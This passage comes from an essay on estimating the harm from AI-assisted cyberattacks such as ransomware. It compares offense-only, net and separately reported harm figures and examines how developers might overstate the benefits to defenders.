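Murray and colleagues estimate harm directly. They modeled nine kinds of attack, including ransomware against small companies. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and split each attack into steps that must all succeed. They then estimated each input without AI and with AI that reaches particular benchmark scores. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI for the ransomware model, and language models playing the part of experts did so for the other eight. The researchers then sampled repeatedly from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of possible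 annual losses.

The AI systems available in 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine models. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, because the field is new and using language models as estimators is still experimental. They could compare human experts with simulated ones for the ransomware model, and the human experts predicted far larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large.

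The results also hold only "in the absence of improvement to defenses". Murray and colleagues left out defenders' reactions because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster, but say these would be easy to add. Since every step of an attack has to work, a defense that makes one step 40% less likely to succeed makes the whole attack 40% less likely to succeed. Two such defenses at different steps would cut success by 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), if getting past one didn't make it easier to get past the other. In the example above, expected harm would fall to $81 million if every company used both.

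Some of the defensive data already exist. Murray and colleagues used BountyBench as one of their two benchmarks and set the level of current AI from the best agent's score for finding flaws, 12.5%. The same agent patched 90% of the flaws when told about them, which could help estimate how quickly companies get repairs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also lists uplift studies as a possible input, so trials with security analysts could supply some of the defensive figures, but such studies are expensive and soon out of date.

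Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, put attack and defense in the same model. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors in which the probability of each depends on the factors leading to it. Their example estimates whether an employee opens a phishing email, given AI's skill at writing and the company's email filter, among other things. They also list defensive data that could go into such a network:

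- how much a filter's accuracy drops when AI has personalized the messages
- how long a security team takes to contain an attack
- how often companies update their detection models
- what a defense costs and how likely companies are to apply it properly

This network is an illustration, not a working estimate. Its designers warn that security companies' reports, a major source of such data, may exaggerate threats to increase demand.

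None of these methods yet deals well with attackers and defenders reacting to each other. According to the workshop report, most risk models describe one likely attack at one point in time, against defenders who don't change. One remedy it mentions is a "defender response function", a rule for how defenders react as attacks change. For example, an assessor might assume that whenever successful attacks double, another tenth of companies install the defense.

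Each rule adds inputs, and the inputs may depend on one another. Five inputs have 10 possible pairs, and ten have 45. The workshop report's alternative is to keep the model simple and update it often. That is probably better for now, because nobody has good data on how defenders react and the AI models change every few months.

### One figure or two?

After doing all this for the ransomware example, an assessor could publish only the offensive side, $225 million, and treat any help to defenders as a margin of safety. Another option is to publish a single net figure, $171 million. A third is to publish both sides with their assumptions: $125 million of added harm from attackers' use of AI, $54 million of harm that the defense prevents, and the adoption rate and delay used to calculate the $54 million.

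Uncertainty affects the net figure most. If attempts, success rate, defensive strength and adoption were all at the ends of their ranges that favor defenders, harm would be about $66 million, which is less than before AI. At the opposite ends, it would be $470 million. Real data don't remove this uncertainty. Mosk found that the share of new flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited didn't change. The share can fall just because firms disclose more flaws. If every company had the defense, an assessor who used the share would put harm at $75 million, while one who used the number would leave it at $225 million.

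Publishing only the offensive side removes two uncertain inputs, though the number of attempts must still be estimated. It also fits the workshop report's view that setting limits on risk may require cautious, upper-bound estimates, while rougher ones may be enough for choosing which defenses to build first. But the total may be too low even without any credit for defense, because a risk model covers only some of the possible attacks. This approach also ignores what defenders lose when a model is withheld from them.

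A net figure can also hide who gains and who loses. Suppose the defense stopped 93% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed at the 60% of companies using it. Total harm would return to about $100 million, so the net figure would show no change. But the protected companies' losses would fall from $60 million to $10 million, while the unprotected companies' losses would rise from $40 million to $90 million. An assessor could show this by reporting the two groups separately, which is easier when offense and defense are already measured separately. The offense-only figure doesn't show the gap either, although it is right about the companies that have no defense.

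Irreversible harms are the best reason for leaving defense out. Expected harm treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million. That may be acceptable for ransomware payments spread over many companies, but not for pandemic deaths, which a later vaccine can't reverse. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. For a threat like an engineered virus, an assessor could report that chance and count only defenses already in place.

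Developers have an incentive to overstate the benefits, which is easiest when they report a single net figure. A company that assumed a 60% cut in success and 90% adoption would report about $104 million, almost no increase, from the same attack results. Vague terms would make overstatement even easier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company's framework for relying on "material uplift" without saying how much that is, and a "net benefit" with no stated adoption rate would be equally vague.

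Publishing only the offensive side removes this temptation, but a developer could still get a low figure by testing its model's attack skills badly. With separate reporting, a company could still claim 90% adoption, but outsiders could check the claim against installation records and redo the calculation. Separate reporting works best if someone other than the developer runs both sets of tests and sets the adoption rate before seeing the results.

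The main objection to reporting harms and benefits separately is that somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and a regulator who sees $125 million in harm and $54 million in benefit will probably subtract one from the other. Subtracting is reasonable for ransomware, where losses are in money and victims can often recover, as long as the regulator can see and change the 60% figure. It is much less reasonable for a biological threat, where the harm alone may be enough to justify holding the model back. For now, the best approach seems to be to report both sides separately and to set limits for irreversible harms without subtracting benefits that defenders haven't yet delivered.
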